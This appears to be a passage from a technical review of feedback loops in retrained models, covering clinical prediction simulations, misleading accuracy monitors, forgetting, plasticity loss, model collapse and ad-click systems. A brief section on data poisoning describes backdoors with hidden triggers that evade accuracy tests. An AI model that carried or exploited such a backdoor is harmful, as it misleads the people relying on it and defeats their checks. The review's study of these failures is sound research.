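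Suppose 1,000 patients with the same test results arrive each year, and 40% of them will have a heart attack if nobody treats them. Treatment halves the risk to 20%, and the hospital treats anyone with a score above 30%. The first model learned from untreated patients, so it gives these patients a score of 40%. The hospital treats them all, and 200 have heart attacks instead of 400. The model retrained on these outcomes gives the next year's patients a score of 20%, so the hospital withdraws the treatment and 400 have heart attacks. The model after that returns to 40%. Over the two years, 600 patients have heart attacks, compared with 400 if the hospital had kept the first model. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because each of these models fits its training data perfectly.

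Liley and colleagues show that repeated updating can either oscillate between two values like this or settle at a score that correctly predicts the risk left after the treatment it leads to. The second can happen when staff give more treatment at higher scores. If a score of s leads to enough treatment to remove a share s of a 40% risk, the remaining risk is 0.4 × (1 − s). Successive scores are then 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and they eventually settle at 0.4/1.4, or about 28.6%. At that point the score is exactly right, but about 286 in every 1,000 patients have heart attacks. Keeping the original score of 40% would have held the number at 240, although the score would have looked badly wrong.

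### False alarms that come true

Retraining on successful treatment makes a model too optimistic, but predictions can also bias the records towards worse outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death. Its warning may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Retraining on such deaths makes the model too pessimistic.

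*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a pessimistic case using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The first model was trained on data from 1996 and 1997. For each later year, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death for every patient who had survived but whom the model had predicted would die. Each change represented a doctor who believed the prediction, gave palliative care instead of treatment, and lost a patient who would have lived. The model was then retrained on the altered records. Wrong predictions of survival left the records unchanged, because the simulation assumed that these patients would die even with treatment.

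In the main experiments, the model began with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it wrongly flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. With a death rate of 10%, 900 of every 1,000 patients would survive, and the model would flag 180 of them. If all 180 then die, along with the 100 patients who would have died anyway, nearly two thirds of the deaths in the new training data result from the model's errors.

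Without feedback, a model retrained every year did better than one left unchanged since 1997, but with feedback it did worse. In a test with a simple model and shuffled dates, the false positive rate kept rising over about 50 updates. The researchers reset the threshold each time to bring the rate back to 20%, but they did so using records that already contained the errors.

Meanwhile the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed steady. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because only the order matters, the AUC doesn't change if a model raises everyone's score by the same amount.

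Training first on a large amount of clean data gave some protection. In one test, the false positive rate of a model that had trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new patients, while the rate for a model that had trained on 1,000 was still 5% after 440.

How fast false alarms rose also depended on the retraining rule. They rose fastest when the model made one small adjustment using only the latest batch of patients, and most slowly when it used all the data, including the original training set. Refitting on the past year alone was one of the worst rules with feedback, although earlier research on clean data had favoured it because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system.

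The most effective repair was to drop every new patient the model had flagged, whether or not the flag was right. Adam and colleagues found that this worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. Dropping a random subset of the flagged patients did nearly as well, and better than dropping those about whom the model was least confident.

False alarms rose more slowly when doctors followed the model 50% to 90% of the time than when they always followed it. In another version of the simulation, doctors' trust fell as the model's false positive rate on the original, clean data rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose threshold had risen so far that it appeared to perform better on that data than before.

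In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) mostly left the doctor out of their simulations and assumed that every false alarm comes true. In this worst case, the decision, the feedback and the update are all automatic. They tested neural networks of different sizes on the intensive-care data, and also used data on income and credit risk.

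Setting the threshold to maximise F1, a score that balances missed deaths against false alarms, gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate performed slightly worse at the start but produced better models on average after 2002. At a false positive rate of 20%, the largest network deteriorated much faster than the simplest model because it had enough capacity to memorise false labels. Standard methods of constraining large networks reduced the damage substantially. Frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the system kept all its old data, but much more if it discarded old records as new ones arrived.

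Correcting a random half of the model's errors, as a human reviewer might, preserved more accuracy than choosing a stricter threshold that produced half as many errors. A stricter threshold removes borderline errors but leaves those the model made with high confidence, while random correction catches some of both. Software did poorly as a substitute for the reviewer. Three methods for spotting false labels struggled to find the ones the model had caused, and on the credit data none of them beat chance.

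### When treatment succeeds

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the optimistic bias using records of 130,000 patients from the same Boston hospital and from five hospitals in New York. Their main parameter, which they varied from 0 to 75%, was the share of a model's correct warnings that staff act on and that prevent the outcome. Clinicians therefore remained in charge of treatment throughout.

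The first experiment divided the Boston records into ten periods. A model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care, the simulation changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, and the model retrained at the end of each period. After every update, the researchers reset the threshold so that the model still caught 90% of deaths, then measured specificity, the share of survivors the model did not flag.

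When only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Most of the loss came in the first two or three rounds, after which performance roughly levelled off. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when warnings had no effect on outcomes, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved a life, and 0.41 when 50% did.

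Another assumption may partly explain why so few successful treatments did such a surprising amount of damage. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them and correctly clears 540 survivors. Successful treatment removes 4.5 deaths from the records, while neglect adds 5.4, all among patients with low scores. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the model then has to flag many more people. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired models even with little or no neglect.

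Using one model can also degrade the data for a different model. In the second experiment, the researchers simulated the New York hospitals using a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When use of the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, although the researchers had not retrained either model.

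The third experiment ran both models at once. When staff acted on one model's prediction, the simulation counted the other model's prediction as invalid, because acting changes the patient's condition. Of 23,053 predictions, 259 became invalid when staff followed 10% of the correct warnings, and 12,803 when they followed 75%. These totals depend on the assumption that every action invalidates a prediction, which is surely too strict for some treatments. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes.

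### Why accuracy is a poor safety alarm

A model that never retrains can also harm patients while remaining accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and four colleagues, gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to give it to everyone decides to reserve it for those most likely to live another six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it helped them most because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

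In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. It also raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

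The reverse happens when a hospital introduces a drug that halves the risk of a heart attack. Without the drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. Giving it to the high-risk group prevents 20 heart attacks but lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups now have more similar outcomes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that whether a change in AUC indicates harm depends on which patients the hospital used to treat and which it treats now.

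| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated no one | Treats high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated everyone | Treats only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Treats patients with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treats only patients with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups and that the hospital previously treated all of them or none. Real hospitals rarely meet these assumptions, so they can't simply look up the answer in the table, but its cases are enough to show that a rise in accuracy doesn't always mean the same thing.

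Calibration, the other usual check, is no safer to rely on. A model is calibrated if 40% of the patients to whom it gives a score of 40% go on to have the outcome. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment had no effect. For example, if a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a heart attack and doctors respond by preventing half of those heart attacks, only 20% of the patients will have one, and the score will look wrong.

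Automatic monitors usually treat a fall in accuracy as a fault. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define degradation as a drop in a metric below its earlier value by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the AUC, a monitor using this definition would raise an alarm about the heart drug but not the radiotherapy. If the alarm triggered retraining that nobody reviewed, the hospital could end up withdrawing the drug, as in the first heart-attack example.

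False alarms that come true can make a model seem more accurate. Suppose the intensive-care model flags 60 of the 100 patients who would die anyway. If the 180 patients it flagged wrongly then die too, it has flagged 240 of 280 deaths, and the share of deaths it appears to predict has risen from 60% to 86%. Adam and colleagues proposed in 2020 that hospitals test for a sudden rise of this kind as a sign of a feedback loop.

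Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring described in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency centred on predictive performance. They want hospitals to track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes instead. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can still mislead, because other things in the hospital change at the same time.

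### Remedies and their costs

Stopping retraining is the simplest remedy, but it works only for a while. Guan and colleagues describe research on 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually became less useful.

Another remedy, which Liley and colleagues discuss, is to hold out a group of patients whose doctors don't see the score, and to retrain on them alone. This may harm those patients. In the heart-attack example, holding out 100 of the 1,000 patients would lead to about 20 heart attacks that treatment would have prevented. A smaller group would have fewer preventable heart attacks but would make the risk estimate less precise, and even with 100 patients the estimate of a 40% risk has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Holding patients out is easier to defend while nobody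 knows whether the score helps than after the hospital has good evidence that it does, because each new held-out group then loses a known benefit.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomized trial, which gives some caregivers access to the model and withholds it from others. The difference in their patients' outcomes shows whether the model helps, which measures of accuracy can't show. When such a trial isn't feasible, they suggest smaller clinical studies. Randomizing the model's advice for individual patients would be harder to introduce. Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinicians would stop trusting a model that gave different answers for two similar patients.

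Hospitals could also record which predictions their staff act on. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this, though they think hospitals would have to stop using the models until they could keep such a record. A retraining system could then leave out the affected patients or mark them with an extra variable. In the retraining simulation, these measures repaired only some of the damage and didn't restore specificity. Leaving out the affected patients also removes many of the sickest, who are already scarce in the data.

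Asking doctors later whether they agreed with a prediction is unreliable, because the prediction may have swayed them. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest recording doctors' opinions just before and just after they see the prediction, for only a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting the ward.

A more ambitious approach is to model cause and effect, so that the system predicts a patient's outcome under each available treatment. In the heart-attack example, a model that included the treatment and the fact that it halves the risk could double the observed 20% to recover the true risk of 40%. The correction is wrong if the estimate of the effect is wrong. If the treatment removed only a quarter of the risk, 30% of the treated patients would have heart attacks, and the same doubling would put their untreated risk at 60% instead of 40%. Adam and colleagues consider some of Liley and colleagues'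 proposals impractical because those proposals require a model of the interventions.

### What the simulations assume

In all of these simulations, the researchers chose how often clinicians follow a score and how often doing so changes the outcome. They did not measure these rates, and the results depend on them. Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. That criticism fits the assumption that every false alarm ends in death. Their own lowest setting of 5% is more modest, but it is also a guess.

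The direction of the bias in a real hospital is also uncertain. The same prediction of death could lead one doctor to treat the patient more aggressively and another to turn to palliative care. Successful treatment would lower the retrained score, while self-fulfilling errors would raise it. These effects might partly cancel out, or each might dominate in a different group of patients. Existing hospital records can't settle this because they generally don't show whether anyone acted on a prediction.

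## Laboratory experiments on drift, forgetting and corrupted feedback

The results of the hospital simulations depend on guesses about how doctors respond to a score. Other researchers avoid such guesses by controlling the data stream and varying only when and how they update the model. This isolates the effect of updating, but most of these experiments include no decisions and no people to react to them.

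### Models that nobody updates

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models age without retraining. Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, waits at hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset, from linear regression to neural networks, for a total of 128 combinations. None of the datasets contained abrupt changes, and every model predicted well at first.

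The experiment simulated 20,000 deployments. Each one trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from some time later, and divided its squared error by the error it had when new. A ratio of 2 means the error has doubled. Models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations, though this figure includes small declines.

Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. Still others kept a fairly low typical error while their results became much less consistent. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year but a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Changes in the data can't fully explain this difference, because both models received the same data.

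Ageing can also distort a model's probabilities without affecting how well it ranks cases. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year test of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models ranked patients as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the real rates. Such drift would make the bank's 4.8% threshold for blocking payments unreliable.

Even models that a company maintains can change in ways their users don't expect. In another study that Guan and colleagues describe, researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and it chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some of the changes may be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently on the same day.

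### How new training erases old knowledge

Training a neural network on new data can make it lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for both old and new cases.

A simple fraud model could score a payment by adding two weights, one for a foreign card and one for a payment made at night. Both weights start at 0. The model first trains on foreign payments made at night, all fraudulent, which should score 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both weights equally because both features are always present, and it stops when each weight is 0.5. The next batch contains only foreign payments made by day, all legitimate, which should score 0. Only the foreign-card weight affects these scores, so training reduces it to 0 and leaves the night weight at 0.5.

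The model now scores the new payments correctly, but it gives a foreign payment at night a score of 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of 0 and 1 would have scored both kinds of payment correctly. Training didn't reach those weights because the second batch contained no examples of the old fraud.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. In this example, replay leads directly to the weights 0 and 1. Engineers can also penalise changes to weights that matter for old cases, or freeze parts of the network. They measure forgetting by retesting a network on tasks it has already learned. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, uses the average accuracy on the previous ten tasks.

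Guan and colleagues point out that forgetting harms future patients who resemble earlier ones and can cause a model to miss rare conditions. A bank has the same problem if thieves return to a method its model has forgotten.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object from a set of 1,000, which gave about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images, was tested on another 200, and then moved on to a new pair without starting afresh.

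Because the tasks don't get harder on average, a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports accuracy of 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th. By then the network was about as good as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Nothing acted on the predictions, and the labels were fixed, so the decline came from the training alone.

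Replaying old data doesn't prevent this. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds, its accuracy began to fall relative to the new network's, and with all 100 it was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's units, its simple neuron-like parts, had become inactive or redundant. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training:

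1. The network makes a prediction and adjusts its weights by gradient descent, as usual.
2. The algorithm scores each hidden unit's usefulness. It multiplies the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average in which the latest value counts for 1%.
3. In each layer, it adds a tiny fraction of the number of mature units to a counter. A unit is mature once it has gone through a set number of updates.
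4. When the counter passes 1, the algorithm resets the least useful mature unit and subtracts 1 from the counter. The unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

Outgoing weights of zero keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give the unit a usefulness score of zero, so without the maturity rule the algorithm would immediately reset it. In the 100-object experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement fraction was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced one unit in that layer about every 200 updates. This eliminated the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights, a simpler method, also worked well on the ImageNet pairs.

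In a further test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk. With no human involvement, it chose its movements, received rewards and trained continuously. With a standard learning algorithm, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the floor never changed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing every time. With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps.

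Larger networks lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually became slower learners, although the larger ones improved at first. The number of training blocks before this happened was roughly

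T = 0.000013 × P^0.827,

where each block is 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, and P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the problem by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion parameters should reach it after 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation from models with at most 314 million. The slowdown was also fairly small, and differences between the training languages often obscured it.

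Experiments that switch tasks abruptly may exaggerate the problem. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) gave images of handwritten digits random labels and repeatedly replaced the labels with new ones. When the labels changed all at once, a simple network's accuracy fell from perfect to chance within 50 tasks. When they changed in small steps, it stayed nearly perfect. But abrupt change can't be the whole cause, because the effect also appeared in the ant experiment, where the floor never changed, and in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models, which trained on a constant mixture of languages.

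The problem matters to a company that keeps training the same network for months or years, perhaps because starting again would cost too much. Retraining from scratch each time avoids it.

### Training on a model's own output

Some models learn partly from data that earlier models generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can lead to model collapse, in which rare kinds of data disappear first and the output may later bear little resemblance to the original data.

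Chance alone can cause this. Suppose 1% of sentences use a rare construction, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. A sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of containing no examples of the construction. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one will produce it. If the construction survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. Real models add further errors because they can't represent the data perfectly and their training methods are imperfect.

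Shumailov and colleagues trained successive versions of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The first version trained on real text, and each later version trained on text that the previous one had generated. Later versions got worse at predicting real text. They produced more of the most predictable sequences, along with some that the first version would never have produced. When each later version also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

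Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to everything collected so far.

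They also proved a version of this for linear models. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the latest batch is one of i batches in round i, and the error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first round. The real data are essential to this limit, because with an equally large dataset made entirely of the latest model's output, each round adds error in proportion to 1/i, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

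Accumulation didn't work perfectly in every experiment. In a test on pictures of faces, an older type of image generator still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think that developers can easily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios, but that the loss of rare cases is a serious concern.

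By late 2026, researchers still seem to disagree mostly about how much real data is enough. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse when estimating a bell-shaped distribution. Even a share that shrinks towards zero is enough if it shrinks slowly enough, but the estimates improve more slowly with smaller shares. In one experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), 10% fresh data was too little to stop errors from building up. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible because they concern different models, and keeping errors from growing is easier than matching a model trained only on real data.

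Most decision systems learn from recorded outcomes, but a bank that has no labels for the payments it blocked can fill the gaps with its model's own predictions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies whether training on such labels causes software to discard inputs that matter. It also describes an analysis by Wu and colleagues, in which a linear model lost part of the true signal when it repeatedly trained on its own predictions.

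### False labels in an automatic pipeline

False feedback can enter an automatic system by accident, such as when a fault deletes some records or people click on things by mistake. Organised users may also deliberately teach a system something harmful, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. If nobody checks the labels, the system gives false ones the same weight as true ones.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes it from model collapse, which can occur without an attacker. Poisoning may make a model worse in general, or it may plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

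How long the damage lasts depends partly on whether the model approves or blocks the affected payments. Suppose a fault deletes half the disputes about a kind of payment that is fraudulent 8% of the time. The rate appears to be 4%, which is below the bank's 4.8% threshold, so the next model approves these payments. The bank loses money, but it still receives labels, and retraining will correct the model once someone repairs the fault. Now suppose false disputes make another kind of payment, with a true fraud rate of 3%, appear to have a rate of 6%. The next model blocks all payments of this kind, so no new labels arrive and the mistake remains after the false disputes stop.

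Corruption can also leave the totals that a company monitors looking normal. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators on a mixture of real pictures and the previous model's output, and studied the effect of adding random noise to that output. With pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. Noise can push pictures of other items into the bag category while it pushes typical bags away from the centre of theirs, so the total number of bags can look normal even as typical ones become rarer. The noise was random, and a deliberate attacker could presumably do more harm with the same amount of corruption.

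### Choosing an update rule

An update rule has to balance old data against new. Iyer, Acharya and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction*, studied this at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where software ranked advertisements, recorded clicks and updated the model every day. One of their rules minimises the error on the latest day's data plus a penalty for moving away from yesterday's weights. They argue that a model retrained from scratch on data that include a holiday such as Labor Day may learn patterns that don't apply on other days. They report that gradual updating outperformed both retraining from scratch and a model that never changed, and that it handled corrupted data better than retraining did.

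Suppose a model estimates how often people click on a certain kind of advertisement. The rate has been 4% on each of the past 100 days, then jumps to 10%.

| Daily update rule | Estimate after 1 day at 10% | Estimate after 30 days at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 4% | 4% |
| Retrain on all the data | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Retrain on the latest day only | 10% | 10% |
| Replay: half from the latest day, half from all earlier days | 7% | 7.7% |
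| Move a tenth of the way towards the latest day, as a penalty on change would | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Retrain on the last 7 days, but only when their average differs from the estimate by more than 2 points | 4% | 9.1% |

The right estimate for the next day is 4% if a holiday or a recording fault caused the jump, and 10% if the jump was permanent. No rule can get both right after one day, because the data are the same in both cases. Gradual updating does well here, but false clicks would also shift its estimate if they continued for a month. The drift-triggered rule stops at 9.1% because the remaining gap is too small to set it off.

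Replay looks poor in this table because the model is a single number. A model that took the date as an input could learn separate rates for holidays and ordinary days, and replay would preserve the holiday rate until the next year. Training only on the latest data would lose it. Vela and colleagues saw a similar effect in a neural network that predicted the weather. When they trained it on three months of data instead of a full year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. But a very long history includes patterns that no longer hold.

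Vela and colleagues warn against relying on data drift alone to decide when to update a model. Some of their models stayed accurate while the data drifted, and others failed without any obvious change in the data. Basing updates on the model's errors would be more direct, but it requires recent, correct labels. The researchers add that automatic retraining can itself go wrong, through forgetting or an unlucky random starting point, and that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid it.

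### Users who react

In most of these experiments, the right answer doesn't depend on the prediction. The model's predictions had no effect on how long the patients in Vela and colleagues' records waited. If a hospital displayed the forecasts, some patients might leave when they saw a long predicted wait, which would shorten the queue. Tests on old records can't show this effect, and neither can tests on photographs, because a network's label doesn't change what a photograph shows.

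Every case in these tests also has a label, while a bank gets few or no labels for the payments it blocks. An update rule that performs best in the laboratory may therefore do worse than the alternatives once predictions affect the outcomes, as refitting on the past year alone did in Adam and colleagues' hospital simulation.

The walking robot comes closest to a deployed system because its movements determine what data it receives. But the floor doesn't adapt to the robot's strategy, whereas thieves change their methods when a bank starts to block them.

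## Measurements from live systems that retrain on automated feedback

In online advertising, software chooses which ads people see, and their reactions train its next version. Most of the laboratory experiments leave out this feedback loop. On large platforms the decision and the feedback are both automatic, and the model retrains every few minutes, hours or days. These platforms also have enough traffic to measure differences of a percent or less.

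### From an empty ad space to the next model

An ad platform usually has a few hundred milliseconds to choose an ad for each impression, which is one showing of an ad. Iyer and colleagues describe how Bing did this. A model predicted the probability that the user would click on each candidate ad. An auction ranked the ads by that probability, the advertiser's bid and some other factors, and Bing showed the winners. The software logged whether the user clicked, collected these labels in batches covering a few hours or a day, and updated the model that would score the next batch of impressions.

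Suppose one advertiser offers 2.00 per click for an ad with a predicted 1% chance of a click, and another offers 0.50 for an ad with a predicted 5% chance. The expected payments are 0.02 and 0.025, so the second ad wins. If the model wrongly predicted a 3% chance for the second ad, its expected payment would be 0.015 and the first ad would win. The platform then wouldn't find out how many people would have clicked on the second ad, so the auction creates selective labels, much as a bank does when it blocks payments.

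A click arrives within seconds, far sooner than a cardholder's complaint about a fraudulent payment. A missing click is weaker evidence than a click, because the user may never have seen the ad. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, therefore train their model towards a probability of 0.01 instead of 0 when nobody clicks. In a matched comparison on past records, this change reduced the prediction error by 0.18%.

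Clicks also depend on where an ad appears. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yandex, the Russian internet company, accounts for this. Its model is given each ad's true position during training. When the model scores a new candidate, the software sets the position to 1, so every prediction is for the top position. This method and a higher learning rate together produced the largest of several improvements to the training. Accounting for position this way should weaken the feedback in Hardt's video example, where prominence raises watch time, but probably doesn't eliminate it, because earlier models chose which ads appeared at the top.

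Because clicks are rare, platforms often save computing time by discarding most of the impressions without one. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *PBODL*, explain how Tencent, the Chinese internet company, corrects for this. If training keeps every click but only a share w of the other impressions, the model's prediction p is too high, and the corrected probability is

q = p / (p + (1 − p)/w).

With w = 0.1, the correction lowers a prediction of 10% to 1.1%. If a fault skipped the correction, the ad would look about nine times as valuable as it is.

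### How quickly a model goes out of date

In the Yandex system, a large model condenses each user's history, up to 8,192 events, into a stored summary. When an ad space becomes available, a smaller model combines this summary with the user's latest activity to make a prediction. In the tests, Yandex added this prediction to the roughly one thousand inputs its existing ad ranker already used.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues measured how much the new input helped. Log-loss is a penalty that grows as the ranker assigns a lower probability to what actually happened. If L₀ is the ranker's log-loss without the new prediction, L₁ its log-loss with it, and C the number of clicks in the test data, then

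gain = 100 × (L₀ − L₁) / C.

On desktop search ads, the version in production had a gain of 11.7 points, meaning that log-loss fell by 0.117 per click. This doesn't mean that people clicked 11.7% more often.

The researchers then tested old user summaries and an old model on held-out records. Summaries that were five days old reduced the gain by 0.38 points, while a model that was six months old reduced it by 3.40. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries often. However, six months is about 36 times as long as five days, and the average loss per day was 0.076 points for the summaries but only about 0.019 for the model. The figures are a good reason not to go six months without retraining, but they don't show whether a model should retrain daily or monthly.

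*X-split Argus*, which shares two authors with the Yandex paper, looked at shorter delays. The researchers froze a model and tested it on records from up to four days after its training data ended, while still giving it each user's latest history. The model's full advantage over the production system was 0.81% in normalised entropy, which is a model's log-loss divided by that of a model that always predicts the average click rate. This advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate it would disappear in about 16 days, though the decline might slow after the four days tested.

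The team responded by updating the model every day with clicks from the latest three days. The model is still one to two days behind because data preparation, training and release take time.

In the older results from Bing, learning from many months of clicks seems to have mattered more than seeing the latest ones. Over three months, a model with daily updates gained about 0.1% in AUC over one that never changed. Its advantage on a measure based on log-loss was about 0.5% midway through and nearly 1.5% by the end. But when Iyer and colleagues tested a model whose updates had stopped more than two months earlier, it had kept most of that advantage. It also beat a newer model trained from scratch on a single week of data about a month before the test.

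### Live tests of updating

Companies run A/B tests to see how users and advertisers respond to a different model. These tests randomly assign users to two versions of a live system. If only the update schedule differs between the groups, a difference in clicks measures the effect of updating.

Such clean comparisons are rare. *AIGQ* (2026) reports one from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where a language model suggests searches on the home page. For ten days, one version learned daily from rewards based on click rates, while the other had its daily updates switched off. The daily updates consistently raised the click rate, but the paper gives the size of the effect only in a graph. The test also provides little evidence about long delays, since the version without updates was probably only about ten days behind by the end.

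Tencent's 2017 test compared two models that updated every 15 minutes with a neural network that updated every several hours. Relative to a simpler model, the slower network raised the click rate by 2.2%, and the two fast models raised it by 4.1% and 5.6%. The fast models also had a different design, so speed may not explain the whole difference. Faster updating should help most with new ads, because older data contain nothing about them. Advertisers replaced 10% to 20% of Tencent's ads each day. On new ads, the fast models' click rates were 23% to 26% higher than the slower network's, which more strongly suggests that speed helped.

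Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adaptation to Concept Drift for CTR Prediction*, tested a different way of adapting at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their system, AdaMoE, averages the predictions of several small networks and gives more weight to those that have recently been accurate. After each batch, the weights become

new weights = 0.5 × old weights + 0.5 × accuracy shares from the latest batch.

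Each later batch therefore halves the influence of the earlier ones. When click patterns shifted one evening in the recorded data, AdaMoE's accuracy fell 30% to 40% less than that of the alternatives. In a live test from 7 to 13 January 2022, its click rate was 1.8% higher than that of JD.com's existing model. The result supports this method of combining predictions, but the test didn't vary how often the model updated.

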